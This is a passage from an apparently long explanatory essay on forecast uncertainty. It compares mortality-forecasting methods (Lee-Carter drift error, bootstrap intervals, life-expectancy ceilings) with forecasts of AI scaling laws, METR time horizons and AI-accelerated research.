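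The most important omission is usually uncertainty in the drift. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift as the average of T yearly changes in the index. This estimate equals the true drift plus the average of the T past shocks. If each shock has variance s², the error in the estimate has variance s²/T.

The forecast applies this error again in every future year. After h years it has grown h-fold, so its variance is s²h²/T. The future shocks add s²h, as before. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

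variance of the forecast error = s²h + s²h²/T = s²h(1 + h/T)

Allowing for drift error therefore multiplies the width of the interval by √(1 + h/T).

| Years ahead | Extra width with 20 years of data (%) | With 40 years (%) | With 89 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 22 | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | 41 | 22 | 11 |
| 40 | 73 | 41 | 20 |
| 60 | 100 | 58 | 29 |

In the earlier example with two ages, 20 years of data gave a range of 49 to 59 deaths per 1,000 at age 80 in 2030. Including the error in the estimated drift makes the range 47 to 61. The size of the shocks is also an estimate, and allowing for that with only 20 steps widens the range by another 7%.

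Lee and Carter had 89 steps and forecast 76 years ahead, so including error in the estimated drift would widen their interval by about 36%. The range for people aged 30 to 34 then runs from 0.07 to 0.46 per 1,000. Including both drift error and the 1918 epidemic would make the interval for the index more than twice as wide as ordinary shocks alone would.

The extra width depends only on the ratio of the forecast horizon h to the length of the data T. If AI progress behaves like a random walk, a forecaster who trusts only two years of data and looks two years ahead needs to widen the intervals by 41%, the same as a demographer who uses 20 years of data to look 20 years ahead.

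AI forecasters often publish a range for the slope and leave readers to work out what it implies. METR's first paper gave a doubling time of 171 to 249 days, so time horizons would grow 19-fold over two years at the fast end and just under 8-fold at the slow end. A prediction interval for the next AI would be wider, because individual AIs also lie above or below the trend. For this reason, Alho wanted to distinguish prediction intervals from confidence intervals and use the second term only for estimated parameters.

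Liu and Yu (2011), in *Assessing and extending the Lee-Carter model for long-term mortality prediction*, measured how drift error affects coverage. They fitted the model to the mortality of Swedish women from 1907 to 2006, used the fit to generate 10,000 artificial histories, and forecast life expectancy from the first 40 years of each. The coverage of their 95% intervals fell from 93% in the shortest forecasts to about 75% at 60 years when they treated the drift as known, but stayed close to 95% when they allowed for drift error. The formula above implies a similar coverage, 79% at 60 years, for intervals that ignore drift error.

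These artificial histories had a constant drift by construction. Real mortality can also change its slope, so its coverage may be worse.

Liu and Yu then drew one shock in twenty from a distribution five times as wide, to imitate events like the 1918 epidemic, and coverage got worse. Coverage improved, often with narrower intervals, when they used the median yearly change as the drift instead of the average. An epidemic in the last year of data changes the average directly but hardly moves the median. With ordinary shocks, the average gave more accurate forecasts.

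### Error in the death rates and the index

Death rates contain chance errors too. If 100 deaths are expected in an age group, the actual number has a standard deviation of about 10, so the standard deviation of the death rate is about 10% of the rate. With 10,000 expected deaths, it is 1%. These errors pass into the estimates of a(x), b(x) and k(t).

*Modelling and forecasting mortality distributions in England and Wales* estimates the size of the errors in a(x), b(x) and k(t) for the years 1951 to 1990. It found the average age profile a(x) very robust, but b(x) and k(t) considerably uncertain. Liu and Yu leave out the errors in both a(x) and b(x) as relatively minor. The two papers can both be right, because Liu and Yu were forecasting life expectancy. The b(x) must add up to 1, so an overestimate at one age means an underestimate at another, and the effects on life expectancy partly cancel.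 They don't cancel in a forecast of the death rate at a single age. If the true b(80) is 0.40 and the estimate is 0.42, the forecast death rate at 80 is 2% too low after the index has fallen by 1, and 6% too low after it has fallen by 3.

Errors in k(t) can even make an interval too wide. Suppose the true shocks have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the measurement error in each year's index has a standard deviation of 0.02. Each yearly change includes the measurement errors of two years, so the changes have a standard deviation of 0.049. A forecaster who treats the index as exact will attribute all of this variation to shocks. Measurement errors don't accumulate from year to year as shocks do, so in a long forecast the shocks' contribution to the interval will be 22% too wide.

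These errors also produce a false pattern in the index. If one year's value is too high, the change from the previous year looks too large and the change to the next year looks too small. The forecaster may then replace the random walk with a more complicated model. *Parameter Uncertainty In The Lee-Carter Model* (2020), a master's thesis, found that estimation error affected the choice of time-series model in two of four simulated cases.

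### A bootstrap step by step

A forecaster can use the bootstrap to carry all these errors into the forecast without deriving a formula for each. The forecaster treats the fitted model as if it were true, generates many datasets it could have produced, makes a forecast from each, and sees how much the forecasts differ.

1. Fit the Lee-Carter model to the actual deaths.
2. For every age and year, draw a new number of deaths from a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events, with the fitted number as its mean. Where the model gives 100 deaths, one draw might be 93 and another 108.
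3. Fit the model to the new deaths. This gives new values of a(x), b(x) and k(t).
4. Draw yearly shocks at random from those in the new k(t), allowing repeats, build an alternative history from them and calculate its drift.
5. Draw one more shock for each future year, add the shocks to the drift, and calculate the future death rates.

In the example with two ages, one round might give a drift of −0.056 and future shocks that add up to +0.08. The index then falls from −0.5 in 2020 to −0.98 in 2030. Another round might give a drift of −0.043 and shocks that add up to −0.15, so the index falls to −1.08. After several thousand rounds, the forecaster discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of results, and the range of the rest is the 95% interval.

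Redrawing the deaths matters most in small populations, and redrawing the drift in long forecasts. But each round fits the same kind of model, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model, however many rounds are run. The method also works only if every refit finds the best-fitting values for its new data, which the refits for the best-known AI scaling law failed to do.

### The Chinchilla intervals

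In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's AI company DeepMind trained over 400 language models to find out how developers should divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They fitted the formula

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training, and E is the loss floor. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D. When a developer has divided the budget C in the best way, shifting a little compute from text to model size no longer lowers the loss. From this condition it follows that the best N grows in proportion to C^a, with a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, model size and text should grow at the same rate.

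Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval for *a* of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues judged this implausibly narrow in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new estimate |
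|---|---|---|---|
| Loss floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| Size exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" used 4,000 bootstrap samples to estimate a, the exponent relating compute-optimal model size to training compute. Its 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, 50 times the width published by Hoffmann and colleagues. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

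One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later explained the cause. Fitting software improves its estimates step by step and stops when the gains become negligible. The team had averaged the errors over all training runs instead of adding them up, which made every gain look hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped too early. In the bootstrap, each refit stopped close to its starting values, so all the refits gave nearly the same answer.

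*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with a more precise reading of the chart and found an interval about 0.045 wide. The narrow interval reappeared when each refit started from the final fit to the full data, which is a common shortcut.

Both reanalyses estimate that a is close to 0.5, so the 2022 paper's main advice still holds. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term of the formula 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

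Lee and Carter left parameter uncertainty out of their range and said so. Hoffmann and colleagues meant to include it, but a calculation error removed nearly all of it. Readers could have suspected an error, even without the data, by comparing the width of the interval with the number of training runs.

### Exponents and loss floors

An error in a scaling exponent distorts a forecast more the further the forecast extends beyond the largest training run in the fit. Zhao and Ren note that the resulting uncertainty increases with the logarithm of that distance. Suppose the largest run has a loss 0.50 above the floor, and the exponent is estimated at 0.15 but could be 0.14 or 0.16.

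| Compute relative to the largest run | Excess loss, exponent 0.16 | Excess loss, exponent 0.15 | Excess loss, exponent 0.14 | Gap between highest and lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.346 | 0.354 | 0.362 | 5 |
| 100 times | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.262 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.190 | 15 |
| 10,000 times | 0.115 | 0.126 | 0.138 | 20 |

In absolute terms, the gap stays at about 0.02 because the excess loss is shrinking. That is accurate enough for a developer who only wants to predict the next model's loss. The same uncertainty is a much bigger problem for estimating how much compute a given loss requires. Cutting the excess loss to a quarter takes 5,800 times the compute of the largest run if the exponent is 0.16, and 20,000 times if it is 0.14. If compute grows fourfold a year, the dates when runs reach these two levels are almost eleven months apart.

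The table treats the floor as known. In practice, the forecaster estimates it from the same runs, and Zhao and Ren point out that its error is tied to the errors in the other parameters. For example, one curve might have a floor of 1.80, an excess loss of 0.50 in the largest run and an exponent of 0.15, while another has a floor of 1.70, an excess of 0.60 and an exponent of 0.131. Over runs that span a hundredfold range of compute, the two curves never differ by much more than 0.005, which is less than the 0.01 precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the chart. At 1,000 times the compute of the largest run, the curves differ by 0.035.

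The two Chinchilla fits follow this pattern, since the one with the lower floor also has the smaller exponents. They predict losses of 1.92 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

A wrong formula can also produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to five different subsets of Meta's training runs and forecast the loss of three larger models. The average error was 5.17%, but its standard deviation across the subsets was only 0.28 percentage points. A bootstrap measures that kind of variation, so it would have missed nearly all of the error. Most of the error came from the assumption that model size and data affect the loss independently. Adding one exponent to link them reduced the average error to 0.70%.

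### Human task times

METR uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of its time horizons. A horizon describes how an AI would perform on a population of possible tasks, as the definition in Nguyen and Fithian makes explicit, and METR's 228 tasks are a sample from that population. METR therefore resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then the AI's attempts at each task, and refits the success curve each time. The resulting intervals often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate. Adding long tasks narrows them. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR 2026).

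This bootstrap treats the human time for each task as exact. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual people's times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. When nobody had completed a task, a researcher guessed the time, and 80% of those guesses are within a factor of four.

In the November reanalysis that changed doubling times by less than 10%, ErnestScribbler also found that uncertainty in the human times widens the horizon intervals by 14%. Because the squares of independent errors add, the extra error must be more than half as large as the one METR already counts to widen the intervals that much.

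Errors that differ from task to task partly average out, but an error shared by all the tasks does not. ErnestScribbler gets a 2.3-fold shift in horizons, in either direction, by assuming that all the recorded times are wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for them raises horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because those who finish tend to be faster.

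Random errors in task times can also bias the newest AIs' horizons upward. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, and the strongest AIs' horizons depend heavily on these tasks. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the task times, measured how much Claude Opus 4.6's horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

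The effect was small before Opus 4.5, so the correction makes the trend less steep. Opus 4.6's horizon is 7.7 doublings above the first GPT-4's 3.5 minutes without the correction and 7.0 with it. The correction lengthens the average doubling time by about 9%, just inside the limit that ErnestScribbler found.

It is unclear whether METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate are too high or too low. METR thinks that correcting for noise might raise them by about 20%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are roughly ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Its author expects this correction to change forecast dates by no more than about a year, since it shifts the level of the trend and not its slope.

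ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people did the harder tasks, a bias that would change the slope. If the people who did the five-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who did the three-minute ones, the latter would need ten hours for the long tasks. Measured by their times, Opus 4.5's horizon would double from 320 minutes to 640, while GPT-4's would stay at 3.5 minutes, and the doubling time between them would fall from 151 days to 131. Redrawing the recorded times cannot reveal this bias, because every redrawn sample contains it. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for it.

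## Judging claims that the trend will flatten or accelerate

A prediction interval built from one curve leaves out the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. People who reject a straight-line forecast usually expect the line to flatten as it nears some limit, or to steepen. Demographers have argued about such limits for a century, long enough to compare many of their claims with what happened.

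### Ceilings on life expectancy

In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel plotted the highest national life expectancy for women in each year from 1840 to 2000. It rose almost linearly, by about 0.24 years per year, from 45 in Sweden to nearly 85 in Japan. If this trend continued, it would reach about 108 by the end of this century.

Oeppen and Vaupel also collected the limits on life expectancy that experts had proposed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not pass 64.75 years without radical innovations. Unknown to Dublin, women in New Zealand had already passed it in 1921. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that remaining life expectancy at age 50 could not exceed 35 years unless medicine learned to slow ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996, although nobody had slowed ageing. On average,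 a population exceeded each limit about five years after it was published.

The trend in record life expectancy is less straight than it looks. The record for women rose by 0.24 years per year before 1900, 0.27 from 1900 to 1950 and 0.23 from 1950 to 2000. The record for men rose by 0.24, 0.26 and 0.15 over the same periods. A slightly S-shaped curve fits the women's record better than a straight line does, and the curve's slope more than doubles between 1840 and about 1925 before falling again. Even with 160 years of data, a demographer could argue for either a straight line or an S-curve.

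### British projections, too low and then too high

The Office for National Statistics compared five decades of official British projections with what followed (ONS, 2025). Projections of life expectancy 20 years ahead were on average 1.5 years too low for women and 2.5 years too low for men. For men, the projected slope was therefore too low by 0.125 years per year, about half the pace at which Oeppen and Vaupel's record life expectancy rose. As an example of the consequences, the OBR, the government's independent fiscal forecaster, reports that the projection made from 1975 data underestimated the number of people aged 60 and over in 2011 by 2.6 million.

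Some of these projections assumed that gains in life expectancy would soon slow. The 1981 projection described earlier had men's life expectancy rising by only three years in about six decades, or 0.05 years a year. But a projection can also be too low without that assumption, because steady percentage falls in death rates add less and less to life expectancy.

Only projections made by 2002 can be compared with 20 years of outcomes, so the average errors don't cover later projections. The statisticians' projections of life expectancy were too high after 2010, as improvement slowed.

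Forecasters made both kinds of error with births as well. The 1965 projection assumed that the baby boom's high birth rates would last and overestimated the population 25 years ahead by 9.5 million. Some later projections assumed that birth rates would climb back to 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population stable. The rate never rose that far, and after 15 years the average projection was too high by 0.2 children per woman.

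### The slowdown since 2000

Recent evidence gives more support to those who believe in limits. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy slowed overall from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Unless medicine can slow ageing, they expect no more than 15% of women and 5% of men to live to 100.

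*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025), by José Andrade and colleagues, tracks life expectancy by birth year instead of calendar year. In 23 rich countries, it rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast rise is two and a half to three and a half months per birth year, depending on the method. Most of these people are still alive, so their life expectancies are partly predictions. But more than half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains before the age of five, when deaths are now so rare that preventing all the rest would add little.

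Record life expectancy for women is now below Oeppen and Vaupel's line, which implies about 90 years in 2024. Japanese women had a life expectancy of 87.1 years that year, only 2.5 years more than in 2000, and women in Hong Kong, who live slightly longer, were also below 90.

Experts who announced a ceiling on life expectancy were wrong for some seventy years. Soon afterwards, life expectancy began to rise more slowly, so anyone who had concluded from those failures that the trend would never slow was also wrong. Nobody has yet observed a ceiling. A demographer in 2000 would have done best to continue the trend as the central forecast and give a slowdown a real chance in every later decade.

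### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

The curve that people have in mind when they predict a plateau is usually the logistic:

h(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Long before t₀, the curve is almost equal to

K e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt)

which is plain exponential growth. K and t₀ enter only through the product K e^(−rt₀). If a forecaster doubles the ceiling and moves the inflection point one doubling time later, the product stays the same, and so does the fit to early data.

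The logistic lies below the exponential by the fraction h/K, where h is the horizon on the logistic and K is its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is 1%, and at half the ceiling it is 50%. METR's intervals for a single AI's time horizon often extend a factor of two in each direction, so one measurement could hardly reveal a bend until the horizon was near half its ceiling. The table uses invented numbers for a horizon that doubles every four months and would be 5 hours today without a ceiling.

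| Months from now | No ceiling (hours) | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.621 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 40 | 38 | 29 |
| 24 | 320 | 242 | 76 |
| 36 | 2,560 | 719 | 96 |

The three curves differ by less than 5% today and by a factor of 27 in three years.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve (a sigmoid) to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but found an inflection point far in the future.

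The choice of scale may explain much of this disagreement. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, or 144 when squared, while predicting eight minutes for a four-minute horizon gives a squared error of only 16. The shape of their curve therefore depends on a handful of recent models. The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. However, METR did not fit its line to minimise that error, and Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair.

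A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's old tasks, the leading horizon rose from 59 minutes in February 2025 to 289 minutes in November, so an inflection in June implies a ceiling between two and ten hours. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, shows that the next model released after the analysis landed above the fitted curve. By March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, before any correction for noise, and in November public models reached 27 hours on the new tasks.

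Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term represents what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models not trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning term. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report, horizons would have doubled by late September, reaching that limit. It is hard to tell whether they did, because METR changed its tasks.

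The mathematical argument for a plateau is that when several S-curves are multiplied together, new ones can sustain growth while older ones level off, but growth stops after the last one does. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which growth can only slow as each component saturates, so that model cannot reproduce a speed-up like the one in METR's trend since 2024. The model Ge and colleagues fitted can, because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

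They say their aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version for the ICML machine-learning conference, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* but repeats that aim. The forecasts are fragile, since changing the measure of error was apparently enough to move the inflection point from the distant future into the past. The case for a plateau is much weaker, because it depends on there being no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Dublin attached a similar condition to his 1928 ceiling on life expectancy.

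### Four curves for the same data

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares the possible curves more evenly. Its author used METR's January suite to estimate every AI's ability and every task's difficulty together, and let ability follow one of four paths over time: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons), a quadratic, a power of time, or an S-curve with a ceiling. All four predicted results left out of the fit almost equally well.

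The forecasts differ far more. The table gives the average date, with a 95% interval, at which each curve reaches a 50% success rate on tasks of two lengths.

| Path of ability | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power of time | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
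| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling differ by ten months for the nearer target and by 31 months for the further one. Each interval in the table assumes that its curve is the right one. A forecaster who gives the S-curve a 20% chance has to accept a chance of nearly 20% that AI never reaches either target, and the data hardly help in choosing that 20%. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the author's prior assumptions.

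A METR researcher replied to the post, pointing out that the series goes back to 2019 and guessing that the straight line or a slightly faster power of time would fit the full series best. The author refitted the curves to all the data, and the scores were still nearly equal. But a single smooth curve fit poorly around the visible kink in the longer series.

METR's November results support the faster curves, if time horizons on the new tasks are comparable to those on the old ones. At the growth rate reported in November, AIs would reach a time horizon of one month of work in about September 2027, six months before the earliest date in the straight line's forecast interval.

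### Floors and breaks in loss curves

Developers can test curves for loss more directly, by fitting them to small training runs and checking them on larger ones. The simplest curve is a power law with no floor, L = A/C^a, which predicts that loss approaches zero as compute grows. In an invented example, the true loss has a floor of 1.80, and the excess above it shrinks with an exponent of 0.15. The largest run has a loss of 2.30. A plain power law that passes through this run and one with a hundredth of the compute is only about 1% off between them. But at a thousand times the compute of the largest run, it predicts a loss of 1.71, which is below the floor, while the true value is 1.98.

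A curve with breaks can change slope at one or more points. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) refitted several curves to five published sets of language-model runs, holding out roughly the 10% of runs that used the most compute. The Chinchilla formula, which has a floor, had typical errors of 2 to 10% on the held-out runs. A power law with two breaks had typical errors of 7 to 13% and did worse than the Chinchilla formula on all five sets.

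The breaks may not be why the broken curve did badly. Bryant and Liu fitted it using a single input for each run, while the Chinchilla formula uses model size and the amount of text separately. Another curve with a single input and no breaks did almost as badly. So the test mainly shows that merging the two inputs reduces accuracy.

Bryant and Liu's own formula had the smallest errors on all five sets, from 0.5 to 6%. It is an S-curve with limits at both ends:

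L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

Here h falls as model size, training and data grow, E is the floor, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a model can only guess evenly among them, so its loss is the natural logarithm of 32,000, or 10.37. L₀ therefore follows from the vocabulary size, while E is still an estimate, with all the uncertainty described earlier.

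No formula beats the others by the same margin on every set of training runs. Videau and colleagues added an exponent that removed most of the error on their own three largest runs, but it reduced the error only from 2.46% to 2.31% on seven large runs from another set. Both tests were small, and their own three runs used only about 10^22 operations each. A leading model may use thousands of times as many, and no published test covers the range in between.

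### How long a trend of unknown cause lasts

Alexander's advice for a trend that nobody understands is to assume that it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to be any moment in the trend's life. Let a be the trend's age and T its total length. Then a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend survives another r years if T is at least a + r, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + r). So

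chance of lasting r more years = a/(a + r)

chance of ending within r years = 1 − a/(a + r) = r/(a + r)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, seven years before the post. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The median remaining time is seven years, but the average is infinite because the probability of the era lasting much longer falls too slowly.

The answer depends on when the trend began. It is 18% counting from OpenAI's first GPT model, which Alexander dates to 2017, and 50% counting from the 2024 speed-up. A trend can also end by accelerating, as METR's earlier trend did in 2024.

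Applied to the mortality record, the rule would have beaten the experts who proposed ceilings on life expectancy. In 1928 the linear trend in record life expectancy was at least 88 years old, so the rule gave a 5% chance that it would end within five years. In 1990 the chance was 3%. In 2000 the rule gave a 13% chance that the trend would end by 2024. The trend did bend in that period, but one unlikely event is weak evidence against the rule. The trend may also have begun before 1840, when the data series starts, so the ages used here are minimums.

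The records for men and women are a better test of what the rule leaves out. In 1950 both lines were 110 years old, and the rule gave each a 31% chance of ending by 2000. The men's record then slowed to a gain of 0.15 years per year, while the women's kept rising at nearly the same pace as before. Men had taken up smoking earlier and in greater numbers, which probably explains much of the difference. A demographer who knew about this difference in smoking had better information than the age of the line.

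Backtests on finished trends cannot reveal this weakness. For half the years in any finished trend, whatever its length, the trend ended before doubling the age it had reached that year, so a test that applies the rule in every year will always support it. The rule fails when people ask about a trend at an unusual moment, for instance because something has just begun to change. Alexander's examples have a similar problem, since they include United Nations projections of birth rates and forecasts of solar power that repeatedly flattened too early, but leave out cases like the British projection of 1965, which continued a baby boom that was about to end.

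### Limits on data, power and money

Alexander puts understanding the process ahead of the duration rule, and the mortality record supports that order. A causal argument should override the curve when its cause can be measured separately and it includes a rough estimate of when or how much the trend will change. The argument from the scarcity of child deaths meets that standard, but Dublin's ceiling did not, because it amounted to a judgement about what medicine would never do. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because of reinforcement learning's share of compute. That prediction also meets the standard, since anyone can check both the date and the cause.

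Running out of text could plausibly limit the trend, but it would probably bend the curve gradually. Developers can train on the same text several times, with a penalty that Bryant and Liu's formula includes. With a fixed amount of text, the lowest possible loss stays above E however much compute developers use, and beyond a certain model size the loss rises again. In an illustration with partly invented constants, Bryant and Liu make data a thousand times more expensive relative to compute. The best plan then uses about 140 times less text and goes through it 1,250 times instead of about three, and the loss rises from 2.14 to 2.66.

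A power shortage is easier to foresee because grids expand slowly, and it would slow the growth of compute but not the improvement of methods. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the published efficiency estimates compared earlier imply that capability would still rise at 66 to 78% of its former rate.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies outside Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That is faster than computing capacity is growing, so revenue growth isn't yet the constraint. But the acceleration need not continue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in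 the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company has sped up. The total can't grow faster than tenfold a year unless one of the companies does.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The main causal argument for acceleration is that AI now helps build its successors. The most detailed evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

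The 1.9-fold estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. For a forecast of the whole field, 1.4 seems safer. Demographers face the same problem with single countries such as Japan, where life expectancy rose faster than the record for decades while the country was catching up.

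METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but this is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

Even if AI caused most of the speed-up, a single measurement cannot show whether the effect compounds. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple model shows how uncertain that condition is. In it, progress used to run at one unit a year and, after two more units of progress, now runs at two. At least three rules fit those facts.

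| Rule for the speed of progress | Progress in the next year (units) | Speed after one year (units a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rises by 1 with every two units of progress | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Doubles with every two units of progress | 3.4 | 6.5 |

Under the doubling rule, the speed becomes infinite after about 17 months, so the rule has to fail before then. As with an S-curve, the early data fit forecasts that soon diverge widely.

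Evidence about the separate steps of the feedback loop can narrow the range. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three steps: better AI adds research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. With compute held fixed, the loop sustains itself only if a 10% improvement leads, after all three steps, to another of at least 10%. If the steps multiply the improvement by 1.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 7.2%, and each round is weaker than the last. With 0.9 instead of 0.6, the result is 10.8%, and the loop sustains itself.

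A shortage of compute for experiments would show up in that middle step. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up without such a shortage rules out the strictest views some economists hold about how far compute limits research. It does not rule out a shortage that appears later, which Davidson had always thought more plausible.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in its recent gains. Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure progress on different internal indices, so their reports may conflict less than they seem to. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's speed-up, similar tools should soon produce a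 measurable speed-up at other developers, and METR's figure of 1.4 should rise.

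## How mortality forecasters widened their intervals

A forecaster who can't rule out a slowdown or an acceleration needs an interval wide enough to include both. Mortality forecasters took decades to build such intervals. They began with ranges that had no stated probability, and their first probabilistic ranges were too narrow.

### High and low variants

Statistical agencies traditionally published a medium population projection with "high" and "low" variants. Actuaries often gave no range. They projected mortality with fixed reduction factors and paid little attention to the uncertainty, as Li, Hardy and Tan (2009) note in *Uncertainty in Mortality Forecasting*.

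Users of a high-variant projection could not tell how likely the population was to exceed it. One agency's range might contain two thirds of outcomes and another's 95%, and the agencies didn't specify which. Lutz and Goldstein add that many variants change only the birth rate. Everyone who will be over 60 in 2050 was born by 1990, so in a projection made in 2004, such variants would all show the same number of pensioners in 2050, as if that number were certain.

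Variants also can't simply be added across countries. Suppose ten countries each have a high variant one million above the medium, and their errors are independent and similar in size. The high variants add up to ten million above the medium total, but an equally likely error in the total is only about 3.2 million (one million times the square root of ten), because errors in some countries partly offset errors in others.

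Lutz and Goldstein advise users either to test their plans against scenarios with no probabilities attached or to use fully probabilistic forecasts. By 2004, agencies in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Austria had published such forecasts. A 2001 forecast gave an 80% probability that people over 60 would make up between 29% and 43% of western Europe's population in 2050, up from about 20%.

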